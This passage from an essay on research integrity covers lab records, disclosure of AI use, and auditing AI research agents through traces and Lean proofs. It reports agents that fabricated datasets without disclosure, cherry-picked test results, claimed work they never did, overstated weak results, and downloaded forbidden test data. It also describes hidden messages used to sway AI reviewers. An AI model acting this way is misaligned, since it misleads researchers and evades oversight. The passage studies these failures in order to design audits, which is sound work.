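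As with invented data, records that other people hold can expose a prewritten notebook. If the building lost power on 9 June, a genuine entry might mention the thawed freezer, but a forger would have to notice the power cut and revise the prewritten entry. Entries that the researcher did not write are a stronger safeguard. The animal facility has a record of how many mice it delivered, a balance can send each weight straight to the notebook, and a colleague who watched a procedure can countersign the entry. Kennedy recommends software that uploads a copy of the data to a secure archive before the researchers can access it. Kennedy also suggests observing important steps occasionally, so that researchers know checks will happen but not when.

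These safeguards are still incomplete. A lab balance or scanner can record the wrong sample, and a team can keep a separate notebook for each attempt and show the journal only the one in which the experiment worked.

### How often authors declare AI use

The notebook entry "ran the analysis" is incomplete if an AI tool chose the method and wrote the code. Most journals currently ask for much less detail than a notebook would hold. *AI and authorship* gives a fairly demanding version of the usual rule, in which authors name the tool, its version and provider, the dates they used it and the tasks it performed.

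Authors declare AI use far less often than detectors find it. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. It flagged only 40 of the 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) submitted before ChatGPT appeared. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024. The detector couldn't distinguish text written by AI from text that AI had translated or edited. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, cites a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of the authors had disclosed their AI use, although the association required disclosure.

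Bans have also had limited effect. In late 2023 the association banned reviewers from using generative AI, and flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 before rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but these figures work out to 26%.

In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report that authors declared AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. In surveys, 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their research, but those surveys ask about general use, not use in a particular paper. Of the authors who declared AI use, 87% said they had used it to improve their writing. Only 6% said they had used it to generate data or other output, and 3% to collect or analyse data. These last two uses matter most to someone checking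 the results.

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) analyzed about 75,000 papers and found that 0.1% declared AI use. They also examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had AI policies, but that AI-assisted writing had grown about as much at journals without one. Declarations rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, according to Times Higher Education. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu's analysis does not establish that the policies caused this increase.

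Detectors are an imperfect way to check whether authors disclose AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in *JAMA Network Open* by March 2025, while few authors had declared AI use. But the detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had declared it. In the rest, AI use may have been too light to detect, or the detector may have missed heavier use.

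Declarations are much more common at two leading computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found a disclosure statement in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of those at EMNLP, a language-technology conference. However, 95 ICLR submissions contained the same statement that the authors had developed all the ideas and analyses themselves, which gives a reviewer nothing specific to check.

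Some authors who do not disclose AI use may be confused or worried rather than dishonest. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals rarely explain how they treat a declaration, so authors may fear that admitting to AI help will lower the rating of a polished manuscript. Many journals also require authors to declare AI revision but not grammar checking, and the line between the two is unclear.

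### Proposals for fuller records

A declaration of AI use is the author's own summary, and it usually comes without evidence that an editor could check. Two proposals from 2026 would attach evidence.

Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, want researchers to treat AI use as a "research object", a term for the package of data, code and documentation behind a paper. The package would record the model and its version, the settings, the prompts, the outputs, and how people edited those outputs. In their demonstration, a small open model drafted a literature review from notes people had written after reading each paper. Its instructions were to use only those papers and to mark any unsupported claim for a human to check. A one-page "inspection card" summarised the settings, the released files and the human checks. Binkyte and colleagues replaced the transcripts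 with hashes so that the released package revealed no confidential text.

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, proposes an "AI Provenance Passport" that covers the whole of a project, from the literature search to peer review. It has six parts:

- which system the researchers used, and how they had access to it
- the task, the stage of research and how independently the system worked
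- which data they gave it
- what they did with its output
- who checked the output and takes responsibility for it
- which safeguards protected privacy, integrity and reproducibility

Authors would supply more detail where AI had more influence, more independence or more potential for harm. Reviewers, editors and publishers would have to complete passports for their own use of AI.

| Approach | What authors supply | Who sees the details | Testing so far |
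|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary declaration | Tool, version, dates and tasks | All readers | Wide use, with many apparent omissions |
| Binkyte and colleagues | Settings, prompts, outputs and edits | Reviewers see a summary, trusted auditors see redacted logs | One literature-review workflow |
| Mohiyeddini | Six kinds of information, scaled to the risk | All readers see a summary, evidence stays restricted | None |

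The passport suits journals better, because an author who used a chatbot to fix commas would have almost nothing to fill in. Binkyte and colleagues' package gives an investigator more information. Both leave the author to judge which uses of AI were important enough to record, and neither would capture an analysis run in a private chat window and pasted into the paper. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that real AI use is scattered across many tools and sessions, and that someone could alter the logs afterwards. A timestamped hash chain would help with alterations but not with missing records. Mohiyeddini states that provenance can't establish that a claim is true or prevent deliberate misconduct.

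### A team that audited itself

Zhou and Yu built a working system for a study of how provincial guidelines for science funding had changed over the years. The system has five mechanisms. Every reported number must come from a source file with a registered hash or a fixed version. A script inserts the number into the manuscript, and nobody may type it by hand. Git preserves every version of the files, and separate ledgers record later changes to the rules and failures to follow them. Before a file leaves the project, an automatic gate scans it for protected information and forbidden wording, and if a person overrules the gate, the ledger must include the reason. Whoever produced a file may not approve it, and AI models from other companies review the work.

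Before the main phase of the project, Zhou and Yu fixed 21 measures of how well this discipline was working. For each measure, they wrote down in advance how someone could inflate it and what it would fail to detect. They also required that a measure with nothing to count be reported as "undefined" rather than 100%.

The project had registered a rule to stop the work if a particular check came out true. The check used data from the final years of the study, which the people running the project had never read. A verification program ran the check and it came out true, so the team withdrew the claim it had hoped to confirm and halted production, as the rule required.

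As in a Registered Report, the team had fixed its response before anyone could know the answer. Zhou and Yu could still have carried on, but the sealed records would have shown that they had broken their own rule. This is only one case, and they report just the true-or-false outcome, so readers can't judge how demanding the check was.

The other measures are less favorable. A program that looks for sentences making a factual claim found 398 in the manuscript text, of which only 151 (38%) were linked to an entry in the register of claims. All 167 registered claims had some evidence attached, but when a person examined 30 of them, chosen at random, only 10 had sufficient evidence. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Zhou and Yu also found faulty links during this audit, which may explain some of the failures, but their rules barred them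 from correcting the links and then raising the score.

This gap matters for every proposal to record AI use. Software can confirm that thousands of claims each have a source, but the automatic checks did not establish whether the source supports the claim. Zhou and Yu had the same problem when they prepared material for a further human check. The material passed every automatic comparison with its source, but they had to withdraw it because it contained unfilled placeholders and gave file locations instead of quotations, so nobody could have judged a claim from it.

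Several parts of the system remain untested. The measure of whether a finished manuscript can be rebuilt exactly from its sources was undefined because the project had not yet registered a finished manuscript. According to a separate ledger, no one typed any of the text's 88,598 characters, and half of its passages came from AI models and half from scripts. This is far more specific than "we used ChatGPT", but the team filled in the ledger itself, and Zhou and Yu give it little weight as evidence.

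The study had no control group because the team could not write the same paper both with and without the system. Zhou and Yu also built the system, ran the project, designed the measures and settled the disputes, a conflict of interest they describe as their most serious limitation. They do not claim that the system improved the research. All the measurements are provisional and come from one laboratory. They show that a small team can keep detailed records that expose its own shortcomings, but not whether a team with something to hide would do so.

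### Cheap records and expensive reading

Zhou and Yu suggest that researchers have neglected such records mainly because keeping them takes time that nobody pays for, and that AI can now do much of the work. An AI tool can certainly list files, compute hashes and maintain a log. But they present the saving as a hypothesis. Their measure of cost has missing values, and their rules do not allow them to claim any saving.

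The team's experience suggests that some of the effort moves elsewhere. In the main project, the gate for protected information and wording blocked all three of its runs, and people had to rule on 234 warnings, all of them false alarms. The formal observation period could not begin until the seventh round of review, partly because the team could not prove the date of one event. Two scripts ran in full when someone had asked only for their help text, and they overwrote a key, which left one sealed file permanently unreadable. The team had to rebuild the unsealing process from a list of hashes.

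Reading the records probably takes more time than writing them. If judging the evidence for one claim takes ten minutes, judging all 398 would take 66 hours, and peer reviewers already decline most invitations. Binkyte and colleagues also warn that without automation their packages could become an administrative burden for authors, editors and reviewers. A journal could instead have someone check 30 randomly chosen claims in about five hours, and only for papers that are very important or have raised doubts.

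Full records also contain information that researchers have good reason to keep private, such as patients' details, unpublished ideas and unfixed security flaws. Replacing a passage with its hash hides the text while letting an auditor confirm later that the researcher has produced the original. Hashing works poorly for short, guessable entries. If a log replaces a patient's date of birth with its hash, anyone can hash all 36,500 or so dates in a century and find the match. Zhou and Yu leave their list of protected words out of the registered hashes for a similar reason. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it prevents this guessing, as long as the researcher keeps the string secret and doesn't lose it.

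Investigators need some details that are kept private. The audit trails that FDA requires must identify the individual who made each change, whereas Zhou and Yu's public records name only roles and institutions. Leaving out names protects staff from public blame for honest mistakes, but outsiders can't tell who overruled a warning. A journal could resolve this by asking for a restricted version of the record that includes names, which editors would open only when they had a specific question.

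## Auditing research done by AI agents

An AI agent that carries out a whole study does everything through software, so it can leave a complete record, called a trace, of the instructions, tool calls, code, outputs and intermediate files. The record is patchy when a person uses a chatbot for parts of a study, because much of that work happens where no software can log it. Journals rarely ask for traces and judge the finished paper instead.

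### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can turn a research task into a finished paper. They invented a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes, so the answers could not have been in the language models' training data. They also secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would be a sign of trouble.

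The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs and one other, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one of its 20 runs and made up a dataset in another. The reason recorded in the logs for making up the dataset was to speed up training or prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed what the system had done, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left this out. Anyone who read only these papers would have thought the results came from the full supplied data.

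Both systems also tended to pick experiments that looked good on the test data, a form of selective reporting that nobody had told them to do. Machine learning researchers normally choose between methods using one set of data and save a separate test set for a final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal scoring step groups of five experiments, and in some trials they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment that had done worst in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment that had done worst in development in 49% of the reversed trials and in none of the others. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10% of the reversed trials and 1% of the others.

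These systems run on models that are now much weaker than the best, but stronger agents have similar problems. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set the conditions for a good follow-up. Nine agents attempted each study with no time limit. An AI judge then checked the 135 papers, with their code and logs, against the scientists' conditions and a list of integrity rules that the agents had received before they started. One rule was that every number must trace to a log. None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

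A single broken rule was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 that failed were not all equally bad. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents, and it passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company. The second judge ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the overall failure rate is approximate.

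To find out what kind of failure this was, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist somewhere in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report that its new method reached 91.3% accuracy on the test data when that figure came from an earlier version of the method. The rules against open cheating, such as typing a result into the code by hand, almost never caught anything.

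Agents overstate weak results too. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the trace helps an auditor. They had a language model look for four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each kind, half of which had the fault. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers had such a fault, this auditor would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers. The auditor was a lightweight model from 2025, and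 the researchers planted some of the faults by hand, so a current model on natural faults might do better or worse. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the full logs and code with any paper that an AI system produced on its own.

### Who writes the trace

An auditor needs the instructions people gave the agent, including any later changes, and the exact model and settings. The trace should also include every command the agent issued, the resulting output, each version of the code and data, and the runs that failed or that the agent abandoned. Some of these items come from ordinary software and others from the agent itself, so they are not equally trustworthy.

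An agent writes each command as text, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the result. This program can copy both the command and the result to a log. If the agent can't edit the log, the log is evidence of what happened. An auditor has to check claims in the agent's own summary, such as "I tested the method on all five datasets", against the log.

An agent's confirmation can be wrong even when the agent is being helpful. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which a team of AI agents ran an X-ray instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory under one scientist's direction. In the third session, the lead agent confirmed a setting for the minimum distance between measurement points. The scientist then looked at a plot of the actual positions and saw that the setting had not taken effect,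 and another agent corrected the code. The lead agent had checked the setting, but confirming that it worked required checking the positions.

Logs of this kind rarely record why someone made a decision. Luthra and colleagues cite a study that tried to reconstruct microscope sessions from the instrument's records and could not fully recover the reasons for decisions. The agents' messages may give reasons, but these are the agents' own account of why they acted. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do, because the models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps and can better control what they write.

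An agent often has permission to write files and run almost any command on its computer, so it could alter a log kept in its working folder. The program that runs the agent should send each entry to storage that the agent's account can't change, and the laboratory should get the log timestamped, as it would a notebook.

### From a run log to a record of claims

A complete log can still be almost useless to a reviewer. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run of more than six hours that leaves over 800 entries, most of them single calls to a model or a tool. Even if every entry is correct, a reviewer who doubts one sentence in the resulting paper has to search them all for the result behind it.

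They propose that agents also keep a record organised around research objects. Anything the agent produces, such as a results table, a draft or a version of the code, is an artifact with its own identifier and hash. Each claim in the paper is also an artifact, linked to the evidence behind it and the result of any check. Nobody may delete an entry, so a corrected claim appears beside the old one.

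| Reviewer's question | Plain run log | Artifact-and-claim record |
|---|---|---|
| What supports this number? | Search the outputs for it | Follow the claim's link to a row in a results file |
| Who or what accepted it? | Look for a review step among the calls | Read the check attached to the claim |
| What did the agent discard? | Compare all the runs | List the rejected artifacts |
| Where did a person step in? | Read the messages | List the instructions and the steps they changed |

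Suppose an agent writes that its method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment produced a smaller gain. In a plain log, the claim is in a draft and the real figure is in a tool's output. In the proposed record, the claim links to the row of the results table it came from, and a checking program compares the two values and marks the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then start with a list of all unsupported claims.

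Yin and colleagues have not tested their design. Its weak point is the link between claim and evidence, because an agent that confuses two experiments while writing the paper may well confuse them again when it creates the link. Checking the links may also be hard. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results, the obvious automatic test, which looks for a paper's number anywhere in the agent's files, accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong place.

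One improved checker works on agents' files as they are. For each number, it scores how well the surrounding words, such as the name of the method or the dataset, match a result in the files, and compares this with the scores of decoys, which are other numbers close to the real one. The checker approved 85 numbers, about a quarter of those it examined, and human labellers agreed with 78 of these (92%). But the labellers also found good support for most of the numbers it did not approve, so a journal could use the checker to clear some claims quickly but should not treat the rest as suspect. A language model given the same evidence cleared more of the genuine claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

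### When research is auditable

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's research as auditable if an independent reviewer can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the output, a structured record of the evidence and the cited sources. The research is not auditable if the reviewer has to repeat the experiments or piece the reasoning together from raw logs.

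The first version of The AI Scientist wrote a paper announcing a more efficient way to train neural networks. The method was more accurate, but it used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The evaluators who noticed this had to reread the code and trace the logs, which took about as much expert time as doing the research by hand.

Two of their measures apply to the links between claims and sources:

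- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of links in which the source really supports the claim.

Suppose an agent analyses a survey of students and makes five claims.

| Claim | Linked source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The survey covers 2,000 students | Survey file | Yes |
| An extra hour of sleep goes with 3 more points in exams | Analysis 14 | Yes |
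| The pattern is the same for boys and girls | Analysis 15, which covers only girls | No |
| Earlier studies found the same | Study A | Yes |
| | Study B, which found no effect | No |
| Sleep helps the brain store memories | None | |

Four of the five claims have a source, so coverage is 80%. Three of the five links support their claims, so soundness is 60%. An auditor needs both figures because the agent could raise coverage to 100% by linking the last claim to the survey file, which contains nothing about brains. Soundness would then fall to three out of six, or 50%.

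Rasheed and colleagues add a measure of how many conflicts between sources the agent reports. In the example, the agent did not mention the only conflict, between Study A and Study B, so the score is zero. Their last measure is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Coverage and soundness depend on what the agent reports. If it ran 100 analyses of sleep and exam marks and reported only the 14th, the claim based on that analysis would still have a genuine source that supports it. Measuring soundness also requires judging whether a source supports a claim, and at a large scale other software will do the judging.

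Defining auditable research as research that takes much less time to check than to produce works poorly when agents produce it very quickly. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took 1,943 hours to write the papers and the AI judge took 63 hours to assess them, or about 14 hours of writing and 28 minutes of assessment per paper. That seems to meet the definition. But Miao and colleagues' agents needed only 15 minutes per report. No human expert can check a report in much less time than that, so by this definition only research that software can check would be auditable. For a journal, it is more useful to ask whether its reviewers have enough time to do the checking.

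### Testing the quality of the record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better-organised trace makes errors easier to find. In each round, the system, also called DiscoveryAgent, tests one hypothesis through a series of queries, and the software saves the complete state after every query. It stores each version of the code in Git with the round and query numbers, and keeps a running summary of the findings in plain language.

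In the experiment, DiscoveryAgent, the commercial AI scientist Kosmos, and a general programming agent repeatedly told to continue each built a program that classifies stars whose brightness varies. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each agent's final report and had a language model falsify 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a check that never took place. They did this five times with different selections. An AI auditor then tried to identify the false claims using the agent's records. The auditor used the same model and settings each time, so differences in its performance should come mainly from the records.

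The auditor's score was its F1, which combines the share of its accusations that were correct with the share of false claims it caught. A perfect auditor scores 1. With DiscoveryAgent's trace, an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965. It did worse with the traces of the other two agents. With only the reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the programming agent.

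Those last scores look worse than they are. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims as false would be right half the time and catch every false one, for an F1 of 0.67. The auditor being tested could also answer "uncertain", which did not count as catching a false claim, and it probably did so often when it had no evidence. That is reasonable, but an editor who has only a report would learn very little from such answers.

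The auditor's mistakes show how a well-organised record helps. Kosmos had written that one set of observations covered 44.3% of the stars, and the falsified claim raised this to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file with the true figure. The programming agent had warned in its report that it used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the removal of this warning, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Two cheaper auditor models did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on DiscoveryAgent's trace but fell further behind on the others, so a good record partly makes up for a weaker auditor.

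Queen and colleagues tested their own system, and on only one task. To make the test fairer, they used auditors from a different company than the model that falsified the claims. They also checked whether DiscoveryAgent's falsified claims were simply easier to spot, and found that its advantage remained. But only the claims were falsified, and every trace was an honest record. The result doesn't show how well an auditor would do if an agent had falsified its records, or whether the underlying analysis was any good.

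They also gave eight machine learning researchers an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper into which the team had inserted 36. Four had only the paper and the code, and the other four also had the trace and an AI auditor that could answer questions about it. The first group found an average of 0.25 inserted errors per person and the second found 3.5, which is the source of the abstract's claim that audit agents help scientists find 14 times as many errors. But the first group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the trace from the benefit of having an AI to read the code. Even with the trace and the auditor, participants found only about a tenth of the errors on average.

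### Using the human safeguards on agents

The methods that keep human researchers accountable also work on agents, and some work better.

A plan is easier to enforce because software can control when the agent gets the data. The agent writes its plan, the software timestamps it, and only then does the software release the dataset. A journal can check the log to verify that the agent did not open the file earlier. An auditor can then compare the plan with the log step by step, which is useful because Lee and colleagues found that agents often reduced the scope of a study without being asked. This procedure cannot rule out that the agent's model saw earlier findings from the same dataset in training.

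Agents need test data that they cannot read, because telling them not to look is not enough. In a second task, predicting how mutations change proteins, Queen and colleagues told DiscoveryAgent to avoid the test data, but it downloaded them anyway. Kosmos also retrieved answers from the internet, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. Luthra and colleagues describe another study in which agents that scored their own work inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. The study's designers had a separate agent do the scoring on held-back data.

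An agent that has seen the test data can be returned to an earlier state, whereas a human researcher can't forget them. After an AI auditor traced DiscoveryAgent's download to a particular round, Queen and colleagues restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the websites concerned and let the agent continue. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

If an agent's analyses run on a server that it can use but not alter, the server can sign each result together with the hashes of the code and data that produced it. An editor could then confirm that a real calculation produced a given number, as a signature from a microscope confirms the origin of a picture. But signatures would only catch numbers that no program had produced, which were about a fifth of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample. Most of the others were real results attached to the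 wrong claims, so their signatures would have been valid.

Keeping all the files takes little effort, because an agent's work is already digital. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could do their analysis only because Lee and colleagues had published the complete file system of every run. The software running the agent has to save the files, since an agent that tidies up its folder may delete ones an auditor would want.

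### Thousands of runs

Complete records are easier to get from agents than from people, but they are far longer, and no reviewer will read them in full. In the three X-ray sessions, the agents changed between 6,800 and 11,700 lines of code per session in the measurement programs alone. For a study of galaxies, DiscoveryAgent trained 190 versions of its model over 16 rounds.

Discarded runs make selective reporting easy. *InnovationEval*, a 2026 case study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, describes agents that trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers corrected for the selection. An auditor with the trace can find such selection by counting the runs. The galaxy study instead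 addressed it by retraining the chosen models and testing them on a separately built sample. About a quarter of the test galaxies had also appeared in the original data, but leaving them out made no meaningful difference.

A trace can't show whether the researcher launched the agent many times and submitted only the most convenient run. Detecting this requires a record that someone else keeps. A university could run all its agents through a central server that counts sessions, and an AI company could in principle confirm how often a customer had started a similar job. Neither would help if the researcher ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

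### Auditors that are also AI

Because of the volume of research, AI will do most of the reading, and AI auditors have their own weaknesses. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a reviewing agent often works from the same material as the agent that wrote the paper, so it can confirm that the paper is consistent and still miss a mistake in the original plan. An auditor built on the same model may also share the writer's habits. Using a model from another company reduces this risk, although the regrading of *Into the Unknown* shows that the choice of judge can double the pass rate.

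Authors may also try to manipulate the auditor. Luo and colleagues cite reports that researchers have hidden messages in their papers to win favourable reviews from AI reviewers, and that this works well. A trace has many more places to hide such a message than a paper does.

Ordinary software can do some checks without a language model, such as confirming that a file's hash matches, that a number in the paper equals the one in the linked table, or that the agent opened the test data only once. In mathematics, it can check an entire proof. For other questions, such as whether an analysis suits the problem, an AI auditor can select the doubtful claims for a person to read. The auditor's log should also be part of the record, so that others can see which claims it examined. Queen and colleagues let their standard auditor read the trace but not change it. A second version can run new analyses,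 but it writes them to a separate folder to keep them distinct from the original work.

### Who answers for the work

An AI agent can't lose a job or a reputation, so the people who put their names on the paper have to answer for the agent's work, including steps they never saw. This is hard to enforce because a finding of misconduct in the United States requires at least recklessness. For example, when The AI Scientist v2 made up a dataset to finish an experiment, no person had decided to invent anything.

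The trace helps settle what the researcher should have known. If it shows that the agent created its own dataset, and the researcher had the trace but never looked at it, an investigator could argue that submitting the paper was reckless. A researcher who had an auditor check the trace, and who read the auditor's findings, has a good defence even if the paper contains an error. Requiring the trace gives careful researchers some protection and makes it harder for others to claim ignorance.

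A trace can also show roughly who made each decision. Luthra and colleagues used AI models to label the messages from their X-ray sessions and to link each decision to the ideas and findings behind it. The scientist made roughly 160 to 220 decisions per session, and between 52% and 62% of these drew on something another participant had contributed, most often a suggestion from the lead agent. A human checker confirmed between 62% and 86% of the chains of events that the models reconstructed. That is accurate enough to describe how a team works, but an investigator would have to read the messages before blaming someone for a particular step. The scientist approved many of the agents' suggestions and took responsibility for them by doing so.

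Laboratories can make auditing easier by giving every agent its own account and recording who launched it. If an agent in a drug trial works under a nurse's login, the audit trail will record its actions as the nurse's.

The law requires less than this for most research. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12), and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

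The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. That exemption doesn't cover a general programming agent, but using one to analyse a survey is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even where the duty applies, six months is short for research, since doubts about a paper often arise years after publication. Journals, funders or universities that want an agent's trace to exist by then will have to require researchers to keep it.

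## Re-running, replication and machine-checked proof

A reader can check some results without knowing how the author got them. If a paper comes with a proof in a formal language, a program can confirm every step, so it makes no difference whether an honest researcher, a fraudster or an AI agent wrote the proof. Checking a calculation requires the code and data behind it, and checking an experiment requires new measurements. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks in a similar order, with formal verifiers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and a language model's opinion near the bottom.

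### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. People or AI systems use it to write definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to follow. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions called axioms. An author could cheat by adding the desired result as an extra axiom, so a careful checker also lists the axioms the proof uses.

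Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 larger problems that the team had to resolve.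 For the most substantial of these, the formal proof takes a different route.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that this statement is the theorem they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can become easy to prove and Lean would accept the proof.

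Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's version of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to none of the infinite families. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works, since a wrong one would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

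The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 prediction about the distribution of prime numbers, was easier to check in this respect because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that found the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or see a record of how they found the proof.

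A Lean check verifies only the Lean code, not the paper that accompanies it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written one. The formal theorem still holds, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

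The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a programming mistake. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated mistake. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

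A formal proof also can't show who deserves credit for it, since a proof built on someone else's unpublished idea would pass machine checking as easily as an original one. OpenAI listed only the company as the author of its 722 papers, which Benjamin Friedman calls highly unusual for mathematics in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The suggested citation in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) names 31 people and no AI system, so a reader knows whom to ask if the statement of the theorem turns out to be wrong.

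In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that mathematicians accept a theorem only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unread proofs use up the attention this requires. Understanding does lag behind checking. Rubinstein's AI-assisted 265-page guide to the Riemann proof still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not fully prove. But this is no reason to doubt a correctly stated theorem that Lean has accepted. The objection has more force against mass-produced papers, because the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is worth anyone's time.

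### Re-running an analysis

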